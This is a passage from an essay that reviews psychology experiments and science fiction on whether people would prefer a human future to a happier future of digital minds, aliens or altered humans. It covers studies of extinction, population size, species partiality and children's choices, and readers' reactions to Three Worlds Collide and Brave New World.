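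The result is good evidence that people care about the quality of the future, but it does not show whether they care who enjoys that future.

Some of the rise from 50% to 77% may be due to differences between the versions other than the quality of the future. The salience version didn't mention the loss of knowledge and culture, and said only that humanity "could" have a long future, whereas the utopia version presented the good future as certain. The preliminary study separately supports an effect of quality, because participants who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. That could partly be because people who are fond of humanity expect more of it.

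A small change to the utopia version would begin to separate the losses. Suppose that after everyone dies, blissful digital minds settle the empty Earth and live there for as long as humans would have. Someone who regretted only the lost happiness may then think that most of the harm lay in the deaths of the first 80%. If most participants reasoned this way, the share who find extinction uniquely bad should fall from 77% towards the control group's 23%. If it stayed near 77%, most participants must have been regretting something the digital minds couldn't replace, such as human beings or their culture, unless they didn't believe the minds were happy.

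### A longer history or happier lives

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate the wish for humanity to continue from the wish for more happy lives in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They asked people to choose between a humanity of one million people at a time that lasts 300,000 years and a humanity of one billion at a time that lasts 300 years. Both options contain the same number of people and the same amount of happiness, so someone who cares only about happiness should be indifferent. People preferred the smaller humanity that lasts longer.

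Coleman and colleagues take this as evidence that people want humanity to exist for a long time, beyond any concern for welfare. They planned to test whether people find more meaning in their own lives when they know that humanity will last. The finding comes from a conference abstract on a first study, and both options involved humans. The same people might also prefer a long alien history to a short one, which would suggest that they value continuity in general and not only their own species.

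Another possible explanation is that people like small populations. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 402 Americans compared happy civilisations that would last for millions of years. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), the average was 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people. It fell to 4.33 for one million against ten million, and to 3.71 for one billion against ten billion. The median participant's ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. That is much closer to the population of the long history in Coleman and colleagues' study than to that of the short, crowded one, so the small population may have been part of the long history's appeal.

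Participants in the experiment on population size read that there would be no shortage of resources and no overpopulation. Caviola and colleagues excluded 11 people who refused to accept this and other information at the start, and another 38 who admitted afterwards that they hadn't assumed it. Even so, several of the remaining participants commented that very large civilisations might be overcrowded. The survey of 403 Americans had the same problem, and checking participants' assumptions evidently reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

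Most of these worries about crowding do not apply to the experiments on adding a single person. On average, participants thought that one more blissful person makes the world better and that one more miserable person makes it worse. The average rating for adding the miserable person was 3.08, on a scale where 4 meant equally good, and the two effects were about the same size. So people seem to treat happiness as a reason to create someone and suffering as a reason not to.

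But participants may value more than happiness in a new person. They gave an average rating of 4.23 to adding someone whose life would be exactly neutral, with as much suffering as happiness. In a follow-up, the average was 4.25 when the world had been empty and only 4.04 when it already contained ten billion people. When a separate group stated the ideal size of an *unhappy* civilisation, the median was 100 people, although zero would have avoided all the suffering. Caviola and colleagues say they don't know why, but suggest that participants may have wanted humanity to go on existing for its own sake.

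People seem to care more about how happy each person is than about how many people there are. In another experiment, 427 participants compared a civilisation of 4,000 people at a happiness level of +60 with one of 6,000 at +40, on a scale where +100 is the greatest bliss imaginable. Participants strongly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation, although total happiness was 240,000 in both. They did the same when the populations were in the millions or billions. A further experiment compared 1,000 people at +100 with one billion people at +50. The larger civilisation had 500,000 times as much total happiness, but participants on average still favoured the smaller one. Those who had been asked to think hard about it favoured the smaller one less than those who answered from intuition.

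In the opening case of ten billion humans against ten billion digital minds, the digital minds have higher average happiness and, because the numbers are equal, higher total happiness. If people applied the same preferences to digital minds, most should choose the digital future. But Caviola and colleagues wrote about "people" throughout, so participants had no reason to imagine anything other than humans. People might give the happiness of digital minds the same weight as human happiness, less weight, or none.

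### A test of the choice itself

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart with, for example, an experiment that recruits 1,600 adults and tells them that one of two civilisations will have the Earth for a million years from the year 3000. The first is the human future from the opening case, with ten billion modestly happy people descended from those alive today. The second is a civilisation of ten billion newcomers from a distant star. Each participant reads one version of the scenario and chooses between the two civilisations.

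The newcomers vary in three ways. They are either humans whose ancestors left Earth long ago or digital minds that those emigrants built. They are either exactly as happy as the people on Earth or far happier. And they either inherit Earth after its people have freely stopped having children and died of old age, or kill everyone and take it. Combining these gives eight versions, with 200 participants in each. In every version, the newcomers have their own friends, art and science but know nothing of Earth's history, so Earth's culture is lost.

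Without the human newcomers, the results would be very hard to interpret. The table gives invented results for the four versions in which nobody is killed, as the percentage of participants who choose the newcomers.

| What participants value | Humans, equally happy | Humans, happier | Digital minds, equally happy | Digital minds, happier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, whoever has it | 50% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
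| Happiness, and also being human | 50% | 85% | 20% | 55% |
| Happiness only in humans | 50% | 85% | 20% | 20% |
| Being human, but not extra happiness | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Happiness, and their own civilisation | 20% | 55% | 20% | 55% |

If participants value happiness whoever has it, they support human and digital newcomers equally, and choose between the civilisations by how well their members live. If they also value being human, they support digital newcomers less than equally happy human ones, but extra happiness raises support for both by the same amount. Researchers could then test more levels of happiness to find out how much extra happiness makes up for not being human.

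Participants who value happiness only in humans don't become more favourable to digital minds when those minds are happier, and neither do participants who see no value in happiness beyond a modest level. Only answers about human newcomers can distinguish the two groups, because only the first group welcomes those newcomers more when they are happier. The distinction matters because many people don't seem to want the maximum of good things even for themselves.

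The last row describes people who are loyal to the civilisation they know. They resist human newcomers as much as digital ones, so a preference for their own species can't explain their answers. They may care about their own descendants or have a status quo bias, and it would take another experiment to tell these apart.

Disbelief could also be mistaken for species partiality. A participant who thinks that computers can't feel will ignore the digital minds' supposed happiness and answer like someone who values happiness only in humans. Researchers should therefore ask afterwards whether participants assumed that the newcomers had experiences and were as happy as described. Excluding those who say no could make the results look too favourable to digital minds, because people who dislike digital minds may be the most likely to say no. It would be better to report the results both with and without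 these participants.

The versions with killing would show how much it matters how the newcomers take over. If killing reduces support for human and digital newcomers by similar amounts, people object to murder, largely regardless of who commits it. If it reduces support for digital minds much more, people may find defeat by them especially humiliating, or may take the violence as a sign that the minds are less benign than they seemed. If even the happiest newcomers get almost no support once they have killed for the planet, participants probably think that no amount of happiness justifies it. However, comparing changes in percentages can mislead, because support that starts at 20% can fall by at most 20 points, while support that starts at 50% can fall by up to 50. A seven-point scale of how strongly people prefer each future would help, provided that their answers don't all cluster at one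 end.

With 200 people per version, the study could detect only large differences in how much happiness matters for humans and for digital minds. In the row for people who value happiness only in humans, extra happiness adds 35 points to support for human newcomers and nothing to support for digital ones. The margin of error on that 35-point difference is about 12 points either way, so the study would clearly detect it. The study could easily miss a true difference of ten points, and even 400 people per version would barely be enough to detect it.

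Attachment can make people prefer a future they don't think is better, so researchers could ask half the sample which future they prefer and the other half which is better. That comparison would need an even larger sample.

In a follow-up, the newcomers could inherit Earth's libraries, languages and music and carry them on, instead of these being lost as in the first study. If support for equally happy digital minds then rose from 20% to 45%, most of their disadvantage would have come from the loss of culture. If it stayed at 20%, participants would seem to care about the human beings themselves, or at least about something that digital minds can't gain by inheriting human culture.

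## Experiments on species membership and unfamiliar minds

The experiment proposed above would compare whole civilisations. Psychologists have already run a smaller version of it with individuals, in which a human and some other being both need urgent help and participants choose which one gets it. They want to detect species partiality, which means giving humans more weight because they are human. (Researchers in this field usually call it speciesism.)

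Most people put humans before animals, but this may be because humans can talk, plan and reason in ways that animals can't, rather than because people favour their own species. Everyday choices don't clearly separate these explanations, so researchers describe animals whose minds are as sophisticated as ours.

### Animals with human minds

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran six studies. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and kept 1,919 after attention and comprehension checks. In the first study, 250 people read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans who were solving puzzles for scientists. Some individuals of each species had very limited minds. Others had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief and guilt. At each level the humans and chimpanzees had the same capacities, and all of them could suffer equally. Two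 individuals then caught a deadly disease, and there was medicine for only one.

When both patients had the higher capacities, 78.0% of participants said the human should get the medicine. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities and the human the lower ones, 66.0% still chose the human, and only 13.6% chose the chimpanzee.

All these minds were simpler than a typical adult's, so the second study included more capable ones. In it, 253 people imagined that scientists could enhance the brains of humans and chimpanzees, so that a chimpanzee might think as well as an ordinary person or far better.

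| The chimpanzee's mental capacities | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the human's | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Equal to the human's | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Higher than the human's | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

The middle row is fairly strong evidence of species partiality, since people would be indifferent if they favoured humans only for their sophisticated minds. But the bottom row shows that mental capacity also matters a good deal. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, the share who would save it rose by about 26 percentage points, and the 53.3% who still chose the human were not reliably more than half. People also considered capacity within a species, with 61.7% preferring the more capable of two chimpanzees and 51.4% the more capable of two humans.

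Disbelief is less of a problem here than in many surveys. In the first study, participants rated each being's mental capacities before they chose, and the researchers excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees as less capable than the matching humans. The pattern was the same when those people were included, and when the researchers excluded anyone who doubted that chimpanzees could suffer as much.

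Participants could still have had reasons other than species to save the human. Humans live longer than chimpanzees, so the medicine might give a human more years of life, and a human patient may have relatives who would grieve for decades. Participants may also have expected the human to have a happier life. In later work, some of the same researchers list lifespan and well-being among the factors they did not control.

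### Loyalty to one's own kind

People can be partial to humans in two ways. They might think that everyone owes something extra to their own kind, as parents do to their children, or that humans matter more, whoever is choosing. Caviola and colleagues separated these views by changing the species of the rescuer.

In one study, participants considered a scenario in which an accident trapped some humans and some equally capable chimpanzees without food, and a single rescuer could feed only one group. When the rescuer was human, 79% said the food should go to the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should go to the chimpanzees. Most participants therefore supported rescuers favouring their own species, but more did so when the rescuer was human.

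Another study replaced the chimpanzees with two invented species of intelligent aliens, the Atlans and the Bredlans. All the individuals in need of help, human or alien, had equally advanced minds. Of the participants who judged a human rescuer, 55.8% said the rescuer should help a human before an Atlan. Of those who judged an Atlan rescuer, 40.1% said the rescuer should help an Atlan first, while 13.6% said it should help the human. Most of the rest wanted the rescuer to flip a coin.

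The answers about rescuers whose own kind was not in danger are the most useful for judging which future is better. When asked what a human should do if an Atlan and a Bredlan both needed help, 95.2% of participants said to flip a coin. When asked what an Atlan should do about a human and a Bredlan, 71.8% said to flip a coin, 18.2% favoured the human and 10.0% favoured the Bredlan. Few participants, then, thought the human deserved more when the rescuer was an Atlan.

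Someone who is loyal in this way can prefer the human future without thinking it better, but they have to accept that a digital mind could reasonably prefer the digital future. Someone who believes that humans matter more in themselves would expect even an unbiased outsider to choose the human future. These results suggest that loyalty is the more common attitude, at least towards intelligent aliens. However, the study had only 214 participants, and people may not want to admit to a stranger that they think their own species is superior.

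### Whether children share the preference

If partiality to humans were a fixed part of human nature, we would expect young children to show it. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine which of two sinking boats they would save. The boats held different numbers of people, dogs or pigs. 222 adults answered the same questions online.

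When choosing between one person and one dog, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person. With one person on one boat and a hundred dogs on the other, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person. Children valued pigs less than dogs, but only 57% of them saved one person over one pig, compared with 93% of adults.

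The gap between children and adults was also large with one passenger on each boat, so the children were not just choosing the bigger number. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much each can feel, so the children did not have a higher opinion of animals' minds either. In a second, smaller study, participants said what a man who always does the right thing would do, and the children again put humans first much less than the adults did.

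Children might simply care less about intelligence, in which case an animal's weaker mind would not count against it. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a story about a magical snowfall that long ago made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All could feel pain and emotion equally. The researchers then used the sinking boats again with 58 children and 64 adults in the US and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. They scored each answer as −1 for saving the person, 0 for being unable to decide and +1 for saving the monkey.

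| Who is on the boats | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person, clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person, less clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Clever person, monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

*Average answers. Negative numbers favour the person and positive numbers favour the monkey.*

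When the person and the monkey were equally clever, the adults clearly favoured the person, while the children favoured the person much less or not at all. A difference in how much adults and children value intelligence can't explain this, since neither option was cleverer. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries tended to save the monkey.

Wilks and colleagues suggest that strong partiality to humans is a socially acquired ideology, which young people absorb as they learn how humans use animals for food and experiments. They found no significant change between the ages of five and nine, so the shift presumably comes later. That timing doesn't prove that people learn the partiality, because unlearned traits such as facial hair can also first appear in adolescence. To show learning, researchers would have to follow the same children for years or compare societies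 that treat animals very differently, and the US and Spain are too similar for that. Wilks and colleagues also accept that young children may already have a weak general bias towards humans.

The children's answers may also depend heavily on how they feel about dogs and monkeys in particular. City children mostly meet animals as pets and cartoon characters. In the first sinking-boat study, children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans over dogs less strongly than other children did, though the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller second study. A child who would save a dog because dogs are lovable has no similar reason to save an alien, let alone a mind in a data centre. So the studies give some reason to think that adult partiality can change, and perhaps that people who grow up alongside friendly digital minds would be less partial. But they are not evidence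 that children would choose the digital future.

### Why psychologists invent aliens

In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) started from a puzzle about why many Westerners are outraged by dog meat but comfortable with pork, although both animals are highly intelligent. They found that people give intelligence major weight when they consider animals in the abstract, but disregard it when it bears on their own behaviour. Using an invented alien avoids this problem because participants have never eaten it and have no existing opinions about it. According to a later summary by Mazor, Risoli and colleagues in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, participants who learned that an animal or an alien was more intelligent were more likely to say that eating it was wrong.

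*Humans first* also used aliens to test whether ordinary people base an individual's moral status on what is typical of its species. Some philosophers argue that moral status does depend on this, which would explain why a severely impaired human counts for more than a clever ape. Aliens suit the test because researchers can decide what their typical minds are like. One group of participants read that typical Atlans have minds as advanced as ours, another read that typical Atlans have simple minds, and a third read about monkeys. Each group chose between humans and non-humans in four pairings of simple and advanced individuals.

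Whether the Atlans were typically advanced or simple made no significant difference to participants' preferences. On average across the four pairings, 55.1% of participants favoured humans over members of the advanced species, and 60.2% favoured them over members of the simple one. About a third favoured neither, which would include anyone who always chose the more capable individual, because their choices would average out. When the alternative was monkeys, 85.3% favoured humans.

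The gap between monkeys and Atlans from the simple species surprised the researchers, because the two had the same capacities. In a follow-up, participants rated them about equally clever and equally humanlike but saw monkeys as much more animal-like. The team tentatively suggests that people have a separate bias against animals. If so, studies of apes and monkeys will overstate people's bias against aliens or digital minds for not being human, and the figures for Atlans are a better guide. Still, people also have associations with aliens, at least from films, and participants may picture friendly or murderous ones.

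### What makes an alien worth saving

Mazor and colleagues left humans out of the choice. Their 652 participants read about pairs of alien species that differed in only one or two details, such as the colour of their blood or whether they recognised themselves in a mirror. In each scenario, a fire trapped a group from each species, and the participant could save only one.

Each participant chose between saving ten aliens with the feature and saving a group without it, whose size depended on earlier answers. Suppose the feature is human-like DNA. The first participant chooses between ten aliens who have it and ten who don't. If she saves those with human-like DNA, the next participant sees eleven aliens in the other group. If he then saves the eleven, the number goes back to ten. Over a hundred or so participants, the number should drift towards the point where about half would save each group.

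In the second experiment, that point was 16.2 for telling very similar things apart, such as two shades of red, 14.6 for learning to connect a light with a treat that comes a second later, and 12.6 for passing the mirror test. It was 12.2 for human-like DNA, 11.1 for the arrangement of the eyes, 10.9 for red blood and 10.1 for the number of limbs. In a repeat with 390 people, every feature had a statistically significant effect except the number of limbs and a tendency to hide when caught stealing.

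These results suggest that people care about signs of an inner life even in beings quite unlike themselves, and often more than they care about resemblance. Participants still preferred beings more like humans, even when there were no humans to be loyal to. Mazor and colleagues think this preference may set a "hard boundary" on the moral status that people would give to AI systems built from very different materials. That looks too strong given their figure for DNA. If most participants had saved the group with human-like DNA regardless of numbers, the other group would have grown by dozens over a chain of a hundred people, but it averaged only about twelve. People might treat a computer differently, though, because it is much less like a human than an alien with unusual DNA is.

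Participants who saved the aliens with human-like DNA also rated them as more conscious, whereas those who saved the other group saw no difference. People may value human biology because they take it as a sign of consciousness, but a separate experiment designed to confirm this found no evidence for it. Participants may instead have adjusted their ratings to justify whom they saved. If people do treat biology as a sign of consciousness, a reader of the opening case may doubt the digital minds' happiness because they lack human biology, even though the case stipulates that they are happy.

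People may not care about a being just because it is conscious. Sytsma and Machery (2012), whose work inspired the Atlans, argue in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* that people ordinarily judge a being's moral standing by two independent cues: its capacity for pleasure and pain, and the complexity of its thinking and way of life. Theriault and Young (2014) explain in a review that earlier psychologists had tied moral standing almost entirely to the first cue. If the second also matters, the bare way of life of the digital minds in the opening case puts them at a disadvantage unrelated to their species, and humans who lived that way might face it too.

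### Separating the features of an artificial mind

Humanlike features in AI systems tend to occur together. A robot with a face usually also talks and seems friendly, so it's hard to know which of these features makes people care about it. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research, to separate the effects of eleven such features. Their 1,163 participants read descriptions of AIs and judged how morally wrong it would be to harm each one.

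In a conjoint experiment, chance decides which features go into each description. Take a simplified version with only two features, a humanlike body and a cooperative manner, and suppose that people give these average ratings of how wrong harm would be:

| | Not cooperative | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| No humanlike body | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Humanlike body | 2.8 | 3.8 |

*Invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.*

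Half of the AIs with humanlike bodies are cooperative, and so are half of those without, so cooperation can't explain any difference between the two rows. The average rating is 3.3 with a humanlike body and 2.5 without one, so the body adds 0.8. Cooperation adds 1.0 in the same ratings. Eleven features with two levels each would give 2^11, or 2,048, possible AIs, too many to study one by one. But each description a participant rates helps to estimate the effect of every feature at once, so researchers need to test only a fraction of the possible AIs.

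All eleven features made people think it more wrong to harm an AI. A humanlike physical body and prosociality had the largest effects. Ladak and colleagues use "prosociality" to cover expressing emotion, recognising it in others, cooperating and making moral judgements. They suggest that people often see AIs as a threat, and that an AI may therefore need to show good intentions before people give it the highest level of concern.

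Having a body mattered for AIs, whereas eyes and limbs hardly mattered in the alien experiments. This may be because all the aliens had bodies with eyes and limbs, and only the arrangement differed, while an AI may have no body at all. A body could also matter because it suggests that the AI can feel. The conjoint method separates a feature's effect from those of the other features described, but not from the effects of whatever readers infer from that feature. The effect sizes also do not give a fixed ranking of values, since they depend on how the researchers worded each feature and how extreme they made it.

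These results suggest that people would probably be warmer towards a far-future digital civilisation whose members have faces, comfort each other and argue about right and wrong than towards one made up of silent, solitary minds, even if both were equally happy. This prediction is only about sympathy. Someone can think it very wrong to harm an AI without wanting AIs to inherit the Earth, and the surveys of attitudes to digital minds found many people who wanted to protect such beings but not to create them.

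### From saving individuals to choosing civilisations

Someone who would save a human before an equally capable alien would plausibly also choose a human civilisation over an equally happy alien one, but rescue experiments may exaggerate how much people would favour a human future when no human comes to harm. In a rescue, choosing the alien means abandoning a living person who needs help. If digital minds inherit an Earth that humans have peacefully left, nobody is abandoned, because the humans who would otherwise have lived there never exist.

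They could also understate it. When a patient dies, humanity survives, along with its languages, music and memories. A person who is happy to flip a coin to choose between a human and an Atlan may still be appalled by the idea of human extinction, just as many participants in the extinction experiments cared about losing the last zebras.

None of the experiments varied how happy anyone would be. Mental capacity is a poor proxy for happiness, because a brilliant being can be miserable. Participants gave weight to better minds, so their partiality to humans has limits, but they might not have given the same weight to greater happiness. Researchers could test this by describing a human and an Atlan with equal minds and lifespans, and telling some participants that the Atlan's life will be far happier.

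A choice between two individuals also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. Someone who values a human only slightly more than an alien will save the human every time, and so will someone who thinks the alien worthless. This matters for the opening case because the digital minds' much greater happiness could easily outweigh a slight preference for humans. Experiments with unequal numbers give a better idea of the preference's strength. Most American adults chose to save one person over a hundred dogs, but dogs differ from humans in much besides species, so this doesn't show how much species alone mattered. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Spanish adults were split roughly evenly between saving one clever person and saving five equally clever monkeys. This suggests that about half of them could value five equally clever minds above one human.

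Most of these studies were about helping, whereas displacement involves harm. The last study in *Humans first* compared the two. When participants could help only one individual, 63.3% put the human before the Atlan, but only 35.1% would harm an Atlan to help a human. So preferring one's own species doesn't usually mean being willing to harm others for it. Participants were not asked whether an Atlan may harm a human, which is the relevant question if digital minds take the Earth by force.

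## Fiction about happy aliens, digital people and altered humans

Science fiction writers ask what aliens may do to humans, usually with the whole species at stake. A story can describe another way of life in far more detail than an experiment can, and readers' reactions show which losses they mind. But nobody samples these readers or controls what they are reacting to, so their comments are better evidence of what reasons people have than of how common those reasons are.

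### A bargain with painless aliens

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the story that comes closest to the choice between a human future and a happier, stranger one. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, published it in instalments on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, the crew of a human spaceship visit an exploding star and meet two alien species on the same day.

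The humans call the first species the Babyeaters. These crystalline aliens have enormous numbers of children, eat nearly all of them while they are fully conscious, and regard this as the core of morality. A child takes about a month to die inside the adult who ate it. One reader calculated that if each adult eats ten children a year, there are about 0.83 dying children for every adult, so nearly half of the species is dying in pain at any time. The Babyeaters are otherwise honourable and peaceful, and they compose a long, careful argument to persuade the humans to eat babies too.

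The second species, whom readers call the Superhappies, are the happy but unfamiliar civilisation. They have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and have no crime or war. They exchange thoughts and feelings through sex. They have no jokes or fiction because they never say what they don't believe.

Humans and Superhappies both find the suffering of the Babyeater children unbearable, but the Superhappies also object to human life. Human adults have theories about why pain is valuable, but human children have no such theories and just want it to stop. The Superhappies think this is reason enough to intervene. The argument is awkward for the crew, who want to rescue the Babyeater children on much the same grounds. They could reply that a scraped knee is far less painful than being digested for a month, but they would then be defending human pain because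 it is mild and no longer because it is good.

In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies propose that all three species change until each can approve of the others.

| Species | What it gives up | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Eating children who are not yet conscious |
| Humans | Pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them before they become conscious; the Superhappies' version of love |
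| Superhappies | Their preference for simple pleasures | The same infant-eating; art that humans like, a sense of humour and more complex pleasures |

The Superhappies do not let anyone decline their plan, and they have the technology to enforce it. When the ship's pilot says no, a colleague points out that the aliens did not offer that option. Even so, Akon, the ship's commander, thinks the Superhappies are fairer than his own side, because the humans had never considered compensating the Babyeaters for changing them.

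Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, *Normal Ending*, humanity accepts the bargain. In the second, the True Ending, an officer responsible for the crew's sanity knocks Akon out because Akon is honest and would keep his word to the aliens. The crew then fly back to the colony of Huygens and make its star explode, which cuts the only known route between human space and the place where the species met. Fifteen billion people live at Huygens, and they get less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. The crew die as well, and their report ends with the pilot saying, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

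The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters in the second ending, so the Babyeater children are presumably saved either way. The endings differ in what humans lose. In the first, humanity keeps its people but is forced to give up part of its nature, including heartbreak and toothache. In the second, it keeps that nature but loses a planet.

### How readers answered

Yudkowsky announced in *Three Worlds Decide* that the second ending would become the true one only if a reader suggested it in the comments before he posted the first. Readers did not vote on the endings. Some suggested blowing up Huygens, but they did not necessarily favour the plan. One worked out that the explosion would protect humanity and leave the Superhappies free to deal with the Babyeaters, but was still unsure about doing it and was "not entirely opposed" to the aliens' proposal.

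The 91 comments on the True Ending in *Three Worlds Collide* divide along similar lines. Several readers would have taken the deal. One asked what humanity was giving up, since no conscious infant would be harmed, nobody would feel disgust after the change, and art and science would flourish with better technology. Another attributed the wish to stay human partly to status quo bias and said that a person already changes enormously between the ages of five and twenty-five. A third would have refused the alterations as a gift but could not prefer the deaths of fifteen billion people to them. Asked how many humans lived elsewhere, he replied that the number would probably not matter to him. He didn't think doing something bad to twice as many people was twice as bad, and suspected that the badness approached a limit as the number grew, which would mean that altering trillions of people could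 be less bad than killing billions.

Readers who opposed the plan stressed that it was compulsory. One said that it was "not a compromise, but an order", and that nobody could know what such powerful aliens really intended. Commenters on *Three Worlds Decide* wrote that identity matters far more to people than overall happiness, and that the Superhappies were offering jokes and paintings in return, which humans didn't need from them. Another argued that it is a mistake for everyone to converge on the same values, even by those values' own standards, because a uniform culture soon runs out of new ideas.

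An objection about precedent is more interesting, because it applies even to a fair and voluntary deal. If humanity compromises with the aliens, and then with each species it meets later, little of what it started with will remain. As an illustration, if each bargain preserved 90% of human values, about 35% would be left after ten bargains and about 4% after thirty, though nobody knows how to measure such a thing. Someone could therefore accept this particular change as harmless and still refuse a policy of accepting changes like it.

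Many readers suggested changes to the offer. One proposed that humans should be born without pain but with the ability to switch it on, which would meet the aliens' concern for children and leave adults free to choose. Another would have given up bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression, and told the Superhappies to stay as they were. These readers evidently minded losing the choice, or losing too much at once, and didn't consider pain itself sacred.

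Their revisions also show that the story is a weak test. The offer combines a life without pain, a habit of eating infants, and no right to refuse, and readers who reject it could be objecting to any of these. Testing whether they object to painlessness would require removing the infant-eating and the coercion. The True Ending adds another complication because the alternative to the happy future is mass killing by humans, so a reader may accept the bargain only to save Huygens.

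As in the surveys, some readers did not accept what they were told. They suspected that two first contacts on one day were a hoax or a test, that the Superhappies would find another way into human space, or that the explosion might fail. Yudkowsky answered some of these doubts in the comments by adding facts about the fictional universe. He also said that he had made the Superhappies as nice as aliens opposed to human values could be, and that some readers had come to agree with them.

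A contributor to the fan wiki All The Tropes, in *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky made the Superhappies too nice for his own purpose. People usually object that "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, leaves a person with nothing but pleasure. But the Superhappies also have friends, invent things, and travel across space to find new people to talk to. They probably do rather well on an objective list account of well-being, although their lives lack some things that many people would put on the list, such as fiction and privacy.

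The readers of Overcoming Bias were an unusual group who had chosen a blog about reasoning, and many of them liked the idea of using technology to improve human beings. One thought that "typical present-day non-singularitarian humans", meaning people who don't expect technology to transform the world, would choose the True Ending, but doubted that this choice was rational. That guess about the public fits with the survey by Anthis and colleagues, in which most respondents wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans. The readers could therefore be more open than the public to altering humans. But they might also be much more willing to kill billions of people to protect the species from alteration. In the extinction experiments, people who had made preventing extinction their main cause were far more likely than the public to find it uniquely bad.

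### Contentment, a higher mind and a better body

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the happy beings are humans whom the World State grows in bottles, sorts into castes, and trains from infancy to like the work they will do. They have plenty of sex, entertainment and a pleasant drug called soma, but no parents or lasting love affairs. The state suppresses great literature, religion and any science that might upset people. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, knows Shakespeare well and defends giving up truth and beauty for comfort. John, who grew up outside the system, answers that he is claiming the right to be unhappy. Mond lists what this includes, from hunger to cancer, and John accepts all of it.

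The pilot's last words in *Three Worlds Collide* clearly echo John's answer, but Huxley's society is easier to reject because its citizens' happiness is shallow even by a hedonist's standard. They need soma because they still get upset, and some are lonely or bored. The philosopher David Pearce complains in *Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering* (1998) that Huxley deliberately gave his society features that would put readers off. Pearce wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, and he imagines happiness that would make people more loving and more curious. Francis Fukuyama sides with Huxley in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He thinks the people in the novel may be healthy and happy but have ceased to be human in the sense that matters, because they no longer struggle, love or face hard choices.

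Fukuyama and Pearce agree that something is missing from the World State, but disagree about whether happiness caused the loss. The novel can't settle that, because Huxley chose to make happiness the cause. In a 1946 foreword, he wrote that the book's most serious defect was that John could choose only between an insane utopia and a primitive village, and that he would now add a saner third community. Not all readers recoil from the World State. A commenter on *Three Worlds Collide* had seen many people discuss *Brave New World* as an actual utopia.

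Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) has no drugs or castes, but the beings that replace humanity are still its descendants. Aliens called the Overlords end war and poverty, and humanity enjoys a long golden age. Then the world's children develop strange mental powers. They lose interest in their parents, stop being separate individuals, and join the Overmind, a vast intelligence that has absorbed many other species. No more ordinary children are born, the remaining adults die, and the Earth is destroyed in the process.

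In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, having human ancestors is not enough to make a successor welcome. The children are humanity's own, and nobody conquers them, yet Clarke writes their parents' experience as bereavement. He also gives readers little idea of whether the children are happy, or whether "happy" still applies to them. Readers who mourn for humanity at the end may do so because they see no sign that the children are flourishing, not because they reject a flourishing successor.

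Early editions of the book carried a note saying that its opinions were not Clarke's. C. S. Lewis, a Christian who opposed schemes for spreading humanity across space, praised it warmly. He admired Clarke for understanding that something might have a higher claim on humanity than its own survival. Lewis's reaction shows that people can accept the end of the species for reasons unrelated to anyone's pleasure. Someone with his religious outlook might welcome union with something greater but not care how much pleasure aliens enjoyed.

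Adults choose to be transformed in Clifford Simak's *City* (1952). In "Desertion", the best-known of its linked stories, scientists on Jupiter convert men into Lopers, a native form of life, so they can explore the surface. Five men go out and none returns. Fowler, who is in charge, assumes the process has killed them and decides to go next, taking his old dog Towser. As Lopers, they find Jupiter beautiful. Their minds are sharper, their aches have gone, and they can talk to each other. Neither can bear to go back, because Towser would become a dog again and Fowler a man.

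Fowler's conversion is about as favourable a case for an unfamiliar body as there could be, because nobody forces him, nobody dies, and he remembers being human well enough to compare the two lives. John Stuart Mill thought that the value of two pleasures should be judged by people who had experienced both, and Fowler has experienced both lives. A sceptic can say that if becoming a Loper also gave Fowler a Loper's tastes, his preference shows only that Lopers like being Lopers. The same problem would arise if a converted human turned back and preferred being human. Fowler's memory helps only if he can explain what is better in terms that his old self would have accepted. To some extent he can, since he already valued a clear mind and a friendship with his dog.

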